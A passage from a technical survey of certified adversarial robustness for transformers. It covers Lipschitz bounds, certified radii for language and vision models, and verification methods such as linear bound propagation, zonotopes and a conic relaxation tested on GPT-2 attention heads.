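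The model with cap 16 needed four times as much training text as the speedrun baseline to match it. The same architecture failed to train without layer normalization or weight constraints.

The model with cap 1 has a small bound of 10 but loses accuracy. All its branches are roughly 1-Lipschitz, and most of the bound comes from a final step that multiplies the scores by 8. Its attention scores lie between −1 and 1, so a token that attends to 128 others can put at most about 5% of its attention on any one of them. This limit probably explains part of the lost accuracy.

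To see where the bound of 10²⁶⁴ comes from, we can run the algorithm by hand. With 12 blocks and every weight norm at exactly 16, the result is about 10²⁷⁵. Most of this comes from attention, whose Lipschitz constant grows with R², where R is the bound on the tokens' RMS norm. R grows by a factor of about 47 per block and reaches about 10¹⁸ by the last attention layer.

Newhouse and colleagues observed a largest activation of 160 in this model on a batch of 393,000 tokens. They conclude that the model operates far from the worst case. However, activations on ordinary text don't limit what an attacker could produce. Even if we could prove that no token's RMS norm ever exceeds 160, the same calculation would still give about 10¹⁰⁷.

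The contrast between 160 and 148,480 also overstates the effect of the weight constraints. The speedrun baseline squares the output of its ReLUs, which turns an activation of 385 into about 148,000. Newhouse and colleagues replaced this function with GELU. Another unconstrained baseline, built with Large and colleagues' software, had a maximum activation of only 1,464.

The LipsFormer row comes from their own adaptation. The official LipsFormer code sets ε to 0, which leaves cosine attention without a finite bound, so they used 0.000001. They also computed the bound with n = 128, the size of an attention head, although n in Qi and colleagues' theorem is the number of tokens. A longer sequence would give a larger bound, but using the bound that grows with √n would lower the result by about 40 orders of magnitude at n = 128.

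### From the bound to a certified radius

Newhouse and colleagues report no certified radii for their transformers, but we can estimate them. Their bound limits the RMS norm of the change in the scores, and a language model has one score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. Two scores can change a lot while the average over V scores barely moves. Converting to Euclidean length adds a factor of √V, so the certified radius is

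r = margin / (√(2V) · L).

All the token embeddings may move at once, each by up to r in RMS norm. A margin of 2 means the top token is about seven times as likely as the runner-up under the model.

| Model | V (approximate) | Lipschitz bound | Certified radius for margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare | 65 | 2 | 0.09 |
| 145 million parameters, cap 1 | 50,000 | 10 | 0.0006 |
| 145 million parameters, cap 8, soft cap | 50,000 | 10¹¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹³ |
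| 145 million parameters, cap 16 | 50,000 | 10²⁶⁴ | 6 × 10⁻²⁶⁷ |

The embeddings have RMS norm at most 1, so the Shakespeare model tolerates a change of about 9% of an embedding's length, which is too small to cover a change of one letter. If the embeddings of two characters have norm 1 and are at right angles, they are 1.41 apart, and certifying the swap would take a margin of about 32. For the 145-million-parameter models, even the best radius is less than a thousandth of an embedding's length. Directly bounding one token's lead over another, as Tobler and colleagues do for feedforward networks, would give somewhat larger radii.

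In the 145-million-parameter runs, spectral normalization used only two steps of an approximate method, and the norms exceeded the cap by around 10%. So a certifier would have to measure the final norms, as with a penalty on the weights, instead of assuming they meet the cap.

### Two designs from 2026

*How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) derives Lipschitz bounds for transformers that apply the same block repeatedly. It uses *Sinkhorn attention*, which rescales the attention weights until the columns as well as the rows sum to 1. The resulting matrix has a spectral norm of exactly 1, so averaging the values no longer contributes a factor of √n. The bound requires constraints on the spectral norms of the weight matrices, but it doesn't require normalized queries and keys.

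The design keeps ordinary residual connections, so each pass through the block can still amplify changes in its input. If each branch is 1-Lipschitz, the Lipschitz bound per pass is 4 when the feedforward branch follows attention and 3 when the two run in parallel.

Other researchers have made the attention layer itself 1-Lipschitz, including its residual connection. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) does this by turning attention into a step of gradient descent on a convex function, the same idea behind the convex potential layer. It also cites an anonymous submission from the same year that starts from a similar convex function but uses *proximal maps*, which never increase distances, whatever the step size.

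### Attention as a gradient step

Furuya and colleagues separate the token that asks, the *query* x, from the *context*, the tokens y₁, …, yₙ that it attends to. Their layer is

x − η · (w₁Ay₁ + … + wₙAyₙ),

where the weights w are the softmax of the scores x · Ayⱼ, and η is now the step size. One matrix A thus does the work of the query, key and value matrices. This restriction makes the weighted average the gradient, with respect to x, of

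log(e^(x·Ay₁) + … + e^(x·Ayₙ)),

which is a convex function of x.

The second derivatives of this function form the covariance matrix of the vectors Ayⱼ under the attention weights. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and the largest squared length of any Ayⱼ. As with the convex potential layer, the step therefore never moves two queries further apart if

η ≤ 2 / maxⱼ ‖Ayⱼ‖².

If the earlier tokens are −10, 0 and 10 and A = 1, the limit on η is 0.02. At the middle token, the gradient changes at a rate of 66.7, so with η at this limit, the layer's derivative with respect to the query is 1 − 0.02 × 66.7, or about −0.33. Dot-product attention at the same point had a derivative of 67.

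This guarantee holds only while the context stays fixed. In self-attention, an attacker who changes the input changes the context too. Furuya and colleagues measure that change by the *Wasserstein-1 distance*, the smallest average distance the tokens must move to turn one context into the other. They prove that the output moves by at most a constant C times this distance, but C depends on the set of possible tokens and the network's depth.

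For a binary classifier that predicts from the sign of a single score F, the two guarantees together would certify the prediction if no token moves further than |F|/(1 + C). With |F| = 0.5 and C = 4, this limit is 0.1. The paper proves that C is finite but doesn't compute it for any trained network.

Its main theorem shows that such transformers can approximate any single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and C-Lipschitz in the context, for any chosen C, provided all tokens lie in a closed and bounded set. For every error tolerance, some network made of these attention layers and convex potential layers stays within that tolerance of the function for all queries and contexts. The network obeys the same two Lipschitz limits, and the result holds for any number of tokens.

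The proof extends the argument that Anil and colleagues used for feedforward networks. It first shows that the class contains the maximum and minimum of any two of its functions. It then shows that for any two inputs and any two values that the Lipschitz limits allow, apart from the extreme case, some network in the class takes those values at those inputs. Maxima and minima of many such networks can then approximate the whole target.

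At least for functions with a single output, the theorem therefore rules out the explanation that Lipschitz-bounded transformers perform poorly because the Lipschitz limits alone prevent them from representing the right function. It doesn't show that training would produce that function, or how large the network would have to be.

The theorem is also hard to turn into a certificate. The full networks add a linear map before the first layer and another after the last, and either map can have norm above 1. The theorem covers only the networks that satisfy the limits overall, which a designer can't check layer by layer. The largest safe step size in each attention layer depends on how large its input tokens can be, which Furuya and colleagues acknowledge is hard to estimate precisely. The proof also relies on taking the maximum of two functions, which has no natural counterpart when each function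 has several outputs. The theorem therefore doesn't cover language models or image classifiers with more than two classes, which output a score for each token or class.

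## Certified accuracy of vision models derived from transformers

Image classification allows a direct comparison between Lipschitz-bounded transformers and convolutional networks, because papers on both report certified robust accuracy on the same datasets at the same radius, 36/255 (about 0.141). At this radius, models that keep some form of attention certify fewer images than good convolutional networks. One model that grew out of transformer research certifies more, but contains no attention. All certified accuracies below use this radius unless otherwise stated.

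### Attention or fixed weights

Hu and colleagues tried to certify 12-block vision transformers in a side experiment to their work on LiResNet. They removed or replaced every part that has no Lipschitz bound. They excluded layer normalization and compared two replacements for attention.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) designed one of these replacements, OLSA (one-Lipschitz self-attention), in *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention*. OLSA makes all the linear maps in attention orthogonal, then combines Lipschitz bounds for the elements of the softmax in a weighted sum. The weights in the earlier three-token example are already orthogonal, so orthogonality alone isn't enough, and any guarantee has to come from how OLSA handles the softmax. Xu and colleagues tested OLSA on language tasks, where they report better results than earlier certification methods for transformers,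 while the image results come from Hu and colleagues.

The other replacement was a *spatial MLP*, which mixes the image patches using learned weights that don't depend on the input image. This restores premise 4 of the feedforward proof. Hu and colleagues also tried replacing the feedforward branch with the linear residual block from LiResNet.

With OLSA and an ordinary feedforward branch, certified robust accuracy was 56.6% on CIFAR-10 and 28.4% on CIFAR-100. Replacing OLSA with fixed weights raised these figures to 62.6% and 33.7%. Making the feedforward branch linear as well gave the best results, 63.3% and 36.5%, with no attention or nonlinear residual branch left in the model.

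LiResNet still did better, at 66.9% and 38.3%. These figures slightly overstate its lead because they match those for a LiResNet with 512 channels, although the appendix lists 256. The 256-channel version reached 66.3% and 37.8%, which is 3.0 and 1.3 percentage points above the best transformer variant.

Hu and colleagues suspect that the main problem is the loose Lipschitz bounds of the attention replacements, since the constant of a convolution can be computed exactly. The experiment doesn't settle this, because fixed weights have a tighter bound than attention but also produce a different set of functions, which may be easier to train under a Lipschitz penalty. The appendix gives no ordinary accuracies, so we can't tell whether the OLSA network misclassified more images or just had smaller certified radii on the images it classified correctly.

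### CertViT: shrinking pretrained weights

*CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023) starts from pretrained transformers, which avoids training a large constrained network from scratch. It first replaces dot-product attention with L2 attention and trains the new attention layers while the rest of the encoder stays frozen. On 14 ImageNet models from the ViT, DeiT and Swin families, this step reduced ordinary accuracy by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

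They then process each layer separately, alternating between two steps. One step moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount β, between 0.1 and 0.25 for the ImageNet models. The other adjusts the weights so that the layer's outputs on training images stay close to the original ones. Finally, they fine-tune the whole network.

The shrinking step reduces the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This sum is an upper limit on the spectral norm, but reducing it doesn't always reduce the norm. For example, the 5×5 matrix whose first row is (2, 2, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1), and whose other rows each shift the previous row by one place, wrapping around, has a spectral norm of 3.7. Moving every entry 0.1 closer to zero removes the small negative entries, which had partly cancelled the large ones, and the norm rises to 3.8. This isn't a flaw in the certificate, because Gupta and Verma measure the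 spectral norms after the weights have changed.

The reported reductions in the Lipschitz bound were very large. For ViT-T/16, the smallest ViT tested, the bound fell from about 2 × 10²⁷ to 10.9, while ordinary accuracy fell from 62.5% to 57.9%. Its certified robust accuracy was 21.7%. DeiT-T, which is the same size, reached 17.3% with a bound of 13.6. The other 12 models had zero certified accuracy. The smallest bound among them was 72.9, which requires a margin of about 14.6 to certify a radius of 0.141.

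They also trained smaller transformers with L2 attention on other datasets and applied the same method. Certified robust accuracy was 33.1% on CIFAR-10, 9.1% on CIFAR-100 and 2.3% on Tiny-ImageNet. On MNIST, at the much larger radius of 1.58, it was 54.5%.

### Does the CertViT certificate follow?

A product of spectral norms doesn't bound a transformer with dot-product attention. In the three-token example, the product is 1, yet the derivative has no upper limit. For this reason, Gupta and Verma switch to L2 attention, and they state that its bound requires equal query and key weights. Their parameter counts are consistent with equal weights. Sharing one matrix between queries and keys in ViT-T/16 saves about 0.44 million parameters, and the reported count falls from 5.7 to 5.2 million.

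Layer normalization is a more serious problem. The standard models the paper starts from contain normalization layers, but the paper never mentions them and describes replacing only the attention, linear and convolutional layers. If the normalization layers remained, the bound has to include their Lipschitz constants.

The final normalization alone, just before the classification layer, multiplies the global bound by 1,000 when γ = 1 and ε = 0.000001. At the reported bound of 10.9, certifying a radius of 0.141 requires a margin of 2.2, but the extra factor raises this to about 2,200. A local bound could be much smaller, but the paper doesn't prove one.

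The reported bound fell by 26 orders of magnitude while accuracy fell by less than five percentage points. Normalization might also explain this, because it largely undoes any shrinking of the weights before it, or the original bound may simply have been very loose. Both explanations are compatible with the small rise in ViT-T/16's accuracy under a standard attack, from 28.2% to 32.4%.

There are smaller gaps as well:

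- The product formula in the paper covers layers in sequence and gives no rule for residual connections, which need the 1 + L bound. Gupta and Verma do name residual branches as one cause of large bounds, so their program may account for them.
- They use 1.12 as the Lipschitz constant of GELU, although its largest slope is about 1.129. Over 12 feedforward branches, this makes a product of the branch constants too small by up to 10%.
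- They estimate spectral norms by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below.

The certificate would follow for a network with L2 attention if the bound included valid factors for normalization, residual connections and GELU, and if the program computed upper bounds on the norms. The paper doesn't show that both conditions hold, so its certified accuracies are not proven lower bounds on robustness.

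CertViT's comparison with other methods also needs caution. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Gupta and Verma report certified robust accuracies of 57.3% for CertViT, 49.3% for GloRo and 54.1% for Local-Lip, which computes local Lipschitz bounds during training. Hu and colleagues report 60.0% for GloRo and 60.7% for Local-Lip with the same type of network, both higher than the CertViT result.

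SpecFormer, another vision transformer, is also designed to control the weights, using a penalty on their largest singular values in the training loss. Its robustness was tested only with attacks, so it has no certified robust accuracy to compare.

### LipShiFT: shifts instead of attention

*LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) avoids attention by starting from ShiftViT, a vision model that exchanges information between neighbouring patches by moving some channels one position up, down, left or right. A shift has no weights, and it is 1-Lipschitz because it never increases the distance between two inputs. The model processes an image in stages, like the Swin transformer, but has none of the input-dependent weights that make attention hard to bound.

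They also change most of the other parts. CenterNorm replaces the original normalization, which divided by a standard deviation. MaxMin replaces GELU, and a linear residual convolution replaces the feedforward part. They train with EMMA, the loss from LiResNet, and bound the network's Lipschitz constant using the Lipschitz constants of its parts, with power iteration for the linear maps.

On CIFAR-10, LipShiFT reached 71.8% ordinary accuracy and 63.2% certified robust accuracy. It reached 43.3% and 34.1% on CIFAR-100, and 36.2% and 28.1% on Tiny-ImageNet. Using training images from a generative model raised certified robust accuracy by two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by slightly less on CIFAR-100.

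LipShiFT's Lipschitz bound includes an unjustified correction for *dropout*, which sets a random share p of the activations to zero during training. Menon and colleagues multiply the bound by 1 − p at inference to compensate. But dropout in PyTorch, the software they used, does nothing at inference, so the deployed network's Lipschitz constant doesn't shrink by this factor. With p = 0.1, the correction makes every certified radius 11% too large, and with p = 0.6 it makes them 2.5 times too large.

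This effect appeared in their own tests when they varied p from 0.1 to 0.6. The highest rate gave the lowest ordinary accuracy but the highest certified accuracy, which they attribute to the correction. The certified accuracies above may therefore be too high. AutoAttack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 65.0%. This doesn't contradict the certified accuracy of 63.2%, because it is higher, but an attack can't prove that a certificate is correct.

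Menon and colleagues also compare LipShiFT with CertViT, but they list the CertViT models at about ten times their actual size. On Tiny-ImageNet, LipShiFT has 49 million parameters and CertViT has 9 million, yet they describe LipShiFT as nearly half the size of CertViT. LipShiFT's larger size may partly explain its higher certified accuracy.

### LipNeXt: 1 to 2 billion parameters

The networks in *LipNeXt* also use shifts, but they have no attention, layer normalization or residual connections. Each block computes

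σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b),

where X contains one vector of channels for each image position, p is a learned position code, and b is a bias. R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each position. S shifts some of the channels to neighbouring positions, and σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged.

Adding p or b doesn't affect the distance between two inputs. The orthogonal matrices preserve distances, and so does S, because channels that leave one edge of the image re-enter at the opposite edge. Taking absolute values never increases a distance. Every block is therefore 1-Lipschitz, and so is any stack of blocks. After the last block, the network takes the Euclidean length of each channel over all positions, which is also 1-Lipschitz, leaving only the final classification layer to analyze.

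Removing the shift lowered certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting all the channels instead of a quarter of them lowered it to 67.4%, perhaps because the network then lost information about where features had been.

*LipNeXt* justifies shifts with a theorem about convolutions that act on one channel at a time and wrap around at the edges. According to the theorem, such a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign. This is false for kernels as large as the image. On a 2×2 image, for example, the kernel with rows (−½, ½) and (½, ½) preserves all distances. The theorem is true if the kernel is at most half as wide and half as high as the image. To preserve distances, a kernel must be orthogonal to every shifted copy of itself. If it had several nonzero entries,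 some shift would make exactly one pair of them overlap, so the inner product would not be zero. The certificate doesn't depend on the theorem, since shifts preserve distances anyway.

Training keeps R and M orthogonal by the manifold method described earlier. To save time, the program approximates the matrix exponential with a few terms of its power series, which lets the matrices drift slightly from orthogonality. It corrects them once per epoch by setting all their singular values to 1. A certifier should use the matrices right after a correction or measure their norms.

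On ImageNet, the LipNeXt model with 2 billion parameters reached 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified robust accuracy. The version with 1 billion reached 55.9% and 40.3%. BRONet, a convolutional network with 86 million parameters, reached 49.3% and 37.6%, or 52.3% and 40.7% with extra training images from a generative model. The larger LipNeXt's lead in certified accuracy is 3.6 points without generated images, but only 0.5 points when BRONet trains on them. It has about 23 times as many parameters as BRONet.

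The improvement is larger at radius 1, where separately trained LipNeXt models with 1 and 2 billion parameters certified 21.1% and 22.4% of ImageNet images, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet. In smaller experiments with 400 ImageNet classes, making a 32-block network four times wider raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth helped less, with no further gain from 64 to 128 blocks.

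### Comparison at equal radius

The table compares models trained without generated images, at radius 36/255. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified robust accuracy, in percent. The first two rows are the transformer variants from the appendix of Hu and colleagues' paper. The CertViT figures depend on the unproven bound discussed above, and the LipShiFT figures depend on the dropout correction.

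| Model | Exchange between positions | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLSA transformer | attention | – / 56.6 | – / 28.4 | – | – |
| Transformer with spatial MLP and linear branch | fixed weights | – / 63.3 | – / 36.5 | – | – |
| CertViT | L2 attention | 75.1 / 33.1 | 46.2 / 9.1 | 36.3 / 2.3 | 57.9 / 21.7 |
| LipShiFT | shifts | 71.8 / 63.2 | 43.3 / 34.1 | 36.2 / 28.1 | – |
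| LipNeXt | shifts | 85.0 / 73.2 | 57.4 / 44.1 | 45.5 / 35.0 | 57.0 / 41.2 |
| LiResNet | convolutions | 81.3 / 66.9 | 55.2 / 38.3 | 44.6 / 30.6 | 45.6 / 35.0 |
| BRONet | convolutions | 81.6 / 70.6 | 54.3 / 40.2 | 41.2 / 29.0 | 49.3 / 37.6 |

The models differ greatly in size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of attention. On CIFAR-10, CertViT has 4 million parameters and LipNeXt has 256 million. But size can't explain the whole gap in certified accuracy, because a LiResNet with 5 million parameters certified 64.4% of CIFAR-10 images, almost twice as many as CertViT.

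A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, trained with generated images, reached 92.7% ordinary accuracy and 81.7% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best convolutional result in the same comparison was 87.2% and 78.3%, and LipShiFT reached 73.6% and 65.2%.

### Is LipNeXt a certified transformer?

Brau and colleagues wrote in their October 2026 tutorial that no transformer has certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The results for the two models in the table that keep attention support this view. OLSA certifies about 10 percentage points fewer images than LiResNet on both CIFAR datasets, and CertViT is further behind even if its bound is valid.

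LipNeXt would be a counterexample only if it counted as a transformer. Its idea of simple exchange between positions comes from research on transformer-like models, and its position code comes from transformers. But it satisfies all four premises of the feedforward proof: each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, that constant doesn't depend on the data, the layers follow one another in sequence, and the weights are fixed after training.

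Its blocks are mathematically closer to a convolutional network than to a transformer. The combined map RᵀSR takes a weighted sum of the channels at a position and its four neighbours, with the same weights everywhere in the image. This is a convolution with five nonzero kernel positions, although the program doesn't compute it that way.

LipNeXt is therefore evidence for avoiding the transformer components that are hard to certify, but it doesn't show that the certificate can be extended to them. It does show that a network can obey a strict Lipschitz limit and still improve as it grows to billions of parameters, which makes it less likely that constrained weight matrices alone explain the poor results of certified attention. Evidence that the certificate extends to transformers would have to come from a model whose weights for combining patches still depend on the image.

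## Certifying ordinary transformers around one input

An ordinary transformer has a huge global Lipschitz bound, or none at all, but certifying one prediction only requires bounding the scores near one input. Verification by relaxation does this by bounding the margin over a small ball around that input, without changing the architecture. It certifies the transformer itself, whereas randomized smoothing certifies a smoothed version of it, but the verifier has to repeat the calculation for every input.

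### Linear bound propagation

Shi and colleagues' 2020 verifier bounds every quantity in the network between two linear functions. Interval propagation, a simpler method, keeps only the lowest and highest value of each quantity, which discards how the quantities vary together. Suppose a query entry is 1 + t and a key entry is 1 − t, where t lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Their product is 1 − t², which lies between 0.99 and 1. Multiplying the two intervals gives 0.81 to 1.21, because interval propagation allows both entries to be 0.9 or both to be 1.1.

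Linear maps pass linear functions on exactly. The other operations in attention need enclosures:

1. **Products of queries and keys.** Let x lie between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. Neither (x − l_x)(y − l_y) nor (x − l_x)(u_y − y) can be negative, so
 l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y.
 In the example, the lower plane equals 0.99 and the upper plane equals 1.01 + 0.2t, so the product lies between 0.99 and 1.03.
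2. **Exponentials in the softmax.** The exponential curve is convex. It therefore lies above any of its tangents and, within an interval, below the chord that joins its two endpoints.
3. **Division in the softmax.** The verifier adds up the enclosures of the exponentials and encloses the reciprocal of the sum between two lines. It then multiplies this by each exponential, using the planes from step 1.
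4. **Weights times values.** These are products again, so the same planes apply.

At the end, the verifier has a lower bound on the margin of the form a · x + c, where x is the vector of the word that may change. Over a ball of radius r around the original vector x₀, the smallest value of this bound is

a · x₀ + c − r‖a‖.

The vector a and the number c depend on r, because larger balls produce wider intervals. The verifier therefore tests several radii to find the largest one that keeps the result positive.

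Working backwards from the margin, layer by layer, gives tighter bounds than working forwards from the input. But in attention, every position depends on every other, so the number of coefficient matrices grows with the square of the sentence length. Shi and colleagues therefore work forwards through attention and backwards through everything else. Compared with working backwards throughout, this reduced the computation time from 140 to 26 seconds in a test on small Yelp models, and the average radius only fell from 0.947 to 0.946. Working forwards throughout took 12 seconds but lowered the radius to 0.599.

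### Loosening with depth

At the centre of the intervals, the planes in step 1 miss the product by the half-width of x times the half-width of y. This error is 0.01 in the example, where both half-widths are 0.1, and would be 1 if both were 1. The chord above the exponential is 0.005 too high at zero for the interval from −0.1 to 0.1, and 0.54 too high for the interval from −1 to 1. In both cases, intervals ten times wider give errors about a hundred times larger. Errors in one layer also widen the intervals that enter the next layer, where the errors grow faster still.

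The table shows the average certified radii on Yelp in 2020, for changes to one or two words.

| Layers | Interval propagation, one word | Linear propagation, one word | Linear propagation, two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.483 | 0.290 |
| 2 | 0.0000002 | 0.149 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 0.035 |

These models used 256-entry token vectors, and their normalization omitted the division by the standard deviation, which makes the radii far larger than they would be with it. At three layers, the one-word radius was 7% of the distance to the nearest word that changes the prediction. On SST, it was 0.173, or 29% of that distance. Shi and colleagues did not attempt BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly at the time.

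Local certificates also differ from word to word, whereas a global Lipschitz bound gives every word in a sentence the same radius. Shi and colleagues used these differences to find the words that matter most to a prediction, on the assumption that these have the smallest radii relative to their length. They checked the result on 100 sentences from SST, which includes human ratings of each word's sentiment. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 2 is very positive or very negative, the words with the smallest radii averaged 0.57 and those with the largest averaged 0.01. Ranking words by gradient size separated them much less, with averages of 0.47 and 0.40.

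### Zonotopes and tighter softmax bounds

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, a method that replaces the pairs of linear functions with *zonotopes*. A zonotope represents each quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared noise variables, each between −1 and 1. The query and key entries in the example become 1 + 0.1e and 1 − 0.1e, with the same e. The terms in e cancel in their product, so only the small term −0.01e² needs an enclosure.

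A classical zonotope can't represent a Euclidean ball exactly, so the ball has to be enclosed in a box. In 256 dimensions, the corners of that box are 16 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. DeepT's *multi-norm zonotopes* can represent the ball exactly because they can also bound the Euclidean length of the noise variables taken together.

Papers disagree on how much this improved the radii. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* reports average radii 28 times larger than the previous state of the art. But Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that DeepT is more efficient than Shi and colleagues' backward propagation but does not give better verification results. Both statements could be true if the factor of 28 was measured against a faster and looser version of linear propagation.

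DeepT was also the first method to certify transformers on long texts in which an attacker may replace every word with any of its synonyms. Three choices for each of 20 words give about 3.5 billion possible texts. Bonaert and colleagues estimate that checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times longer than running DeepT on the texts they certified. Balls around word vectors cover only substitutions, but *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out that attackers can also insert, delete or swap words.

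Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, improved the treatment of the softmax. Splitting it into exponentials, a sum and a division can lose the fact that the same exponential appears above and below the division line. Suppose two scores each lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Dividing the interval for one exponential by the interval for the sum gives a weight between 0.18 and 1.36, although no weight can exceed 1. If we instead write the weight as

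1/(1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)),

each score appears only once, and the interval is 0.27 to 0.73, which is exact. Wei and colleagues derive curved bounds from this kind of rewriting and from another that uses the logarithm of the sum of exponentials. Their lower bounds are convex and their upper bounds concave, so convex optimization can use them directly, and any tangent plane gives a valid linear bound. They show, by proof or numerically, that the new bounds are tighter than the earlier linear ones.

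### Planes tuned to the input

Two verifiers from 2026 tighten the products in attention. The upper plane in step 1 has a mirror image,

xy ≤ l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y,

which equals 1.01 − 0.2t in the example. Each plane alone gives an upper limit of 1.03, but their average is 1.01 for every t. Any weighted average of two valid upper bounds is also valid, so a verifier can adjust the weights to the input it is certifying.

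Huang and colleagues choose the weights by gradient descent to maximize the lower bound on the margin. They point out that Shi and colleagues' planes have the smallest possible average error over all x and y in their intervals, but verification depends on the error at the worst input. In three-layer models, tuning the weights raised the average radius from 0.1300 to 0.1415 on Yelp and from 0.2706 to 0.2786 on SST. Testing one radius took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 for fixed planes. Finding the largest radius for one word took about 15 tests, or up to 25 minutes.

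BuFFeT, introduced in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), uses the same family of planes but derives it differently. The smaller of two bounds a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b), so existing techniques for enclosing ReLU also apply to products in attention. Tuning made almost no difference with one layer, but with six layers the largest certified change was up to 3.6 times the baseline's. Liu and colleagues measured changes by the sum of the absolute values of their entries instead of by Euclidean length.

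Their largest complete transformer had six layers and a width of 512, and its normalization again left out the division. It had about 9.4 million weights outside the word embeddings, compared with about 85 million outside the embeddings in GPT-2 small, from 2019. They also verified a four-layer TinyBERT, a compact language model, with a gain of up to about 2.7 times. Huang and colleagues stopped at three layers, citing limited GPU resources and the limits of current verification techniques.

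### How hard is a single attention head?

None of these verifiers guarantees how close its bound is to the true worst case, so when a certified radius is small, we can't tell whether the model is fragile or the bound is loose. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) addresses this for one attention head with fixed weights. Each token may move within a convex set, such as a ball or a box, and the goal is to find the largest value the head's output can reach in a chosen direction.

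Computing an attention head's worst output is NP-hard even with only two tokens, one of which is the query, if each token may move anywhere in a box. The proof uses a known hard problem, *maximum cut*, which is to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Let u and u′ be the changes to the two tokens, with every entry between −1 and 1. The score between the tokens can take the form u · Qu′, which is largest at corners of the boxes, where every entry is 1 or −1. Ataei builds Q from the links of the network so that the largest score is four times the number of links in the maximum cut. The head's output rises with this score, so computing the worst output would also solve maximum cut.

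Approximation is also hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get within 0.5% of the output's range for heads of this kind whose score can range over an interval of length 1.12 to 2. Both hardness results depend on the tokens lying in boxes. If the two tokens instead lie in balls centred at zero and the values are fixed, the largest score is ‖Q‖₂ times the product of the two radii. Ataei leaves open whether the problem for balls becomes hard with more keys or with values that vary.

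With a fixed query, each score depends on only one token, and the worst case can be computed exactly. Consider a head that reads two keys. One has score 0 and value 0, and the other has score z and value 1 − z, where an attacker may choose z between −1 and 1. The output is

e^z(1 − z)/(1 + e^z).

It can reach a level λ only if e^z(1 − z − λ) − λ is at least 0 for some z. This expression is largest at z = −λ, where it equals e^(−λ) − λ. That maximum is zero at λ ≈ 0.567, which is therefore the worst case. With more keys, each key adds its own term, and a program can maximize the terms separately. If the attacker has to choose from a list of words, the program can repeat this for every candidate query, so word substitutions can also be solved exactly for a single head.

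### The conic relaxation

In the example, bounding the weight and the value separately gives a much looser bound. The largest weight is 0.73, at z = 1, and the largest value is 2, at z = −1. Their product is 1.46, although no single input produces both.

For a varying query, Ataei avoids most of this loss with a *relaxation*, an easier optimization problem whose maximum is never below the true one. The relaxation introduces a new variable for every product of two unknowns, such as an attention weight times a change in a token, and arranges these variables in a matrix. For an actual input, this matrix has rank one and no negative eigenvalues. The relaxation drops the nonconvex rank condition and keeps the convex eigenvalue condition. Because the products are variables, the relaxation still links the attention weights to the token changes they multiply.

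The softmax requires each weight to equal e^t, where t is the logarithm of the weight. The condition that the weight is at least e^t is convex, so the relaxation includes it exactly. The condition that the weight is at most e^t is not convex, so the relaxation replaces the exponential with a chord. Over an interval of width w, the chord is too high by at most w²/8 times the largest value of the exponential there. The width is roughly proportional to the radius of the allowed change, so this error shrinks with the square of the radius. Ataei proves the same for the errors from dropping the rank condition. Halving a small radius therefore cuts the error to about a quarter, while the distance the output can move only halves. He also constructs a case where the error shrinks no faster than the square of the radius, so no better analysis could improve the rate for this relaxation.

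Rounding matters here too. In 230 of 60,154 cases in a preliminary run, the solver's result was lower than a value the head could reach. Ataei's program therefore computes a slightly higher bound that stays valid even if the solver's solution is inaccurate.

### Results on GPT-2 small

Ataei tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five short prompts. The table compares the relaxation with CROWN, the linear propagation method that Shi and colleagues built on, and with α-CROWN, which tunes its linear bounds. Each radius is a fraction of the token's length, and the other numbers are median errors as a fraction of the distance the head's output can move.

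| Query | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Fixed | 1% | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.022 |
| Varying | 0.1% | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.009 |
| Varying | 1% | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

The relaxation was tighter than both methods on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. For fixed queries, Ataei measured the errors against exact worst cases, so they don't depend on how well an attack worked. CROWN's error also shrank roughly with the square of the radius, but it started larger.

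Part of the difference arises because linear propagation bounds one operation at a time and adds up the worst cases, even if no single input produces them all. For example, if a token with 768 entries moves within a ball of radius r before layer normalization, the squares of the changes add at most r²/768 to the variance. Bounding each entry separately lets all of them move by almost r at once, which gives 767 times as much. Tuning the planes can't remove this kind of error. Ataei examined the nonlinear part of whole GPT-2 blocks and found that adding up the separate maxima overestimated the true maximum by a median factor of 140.

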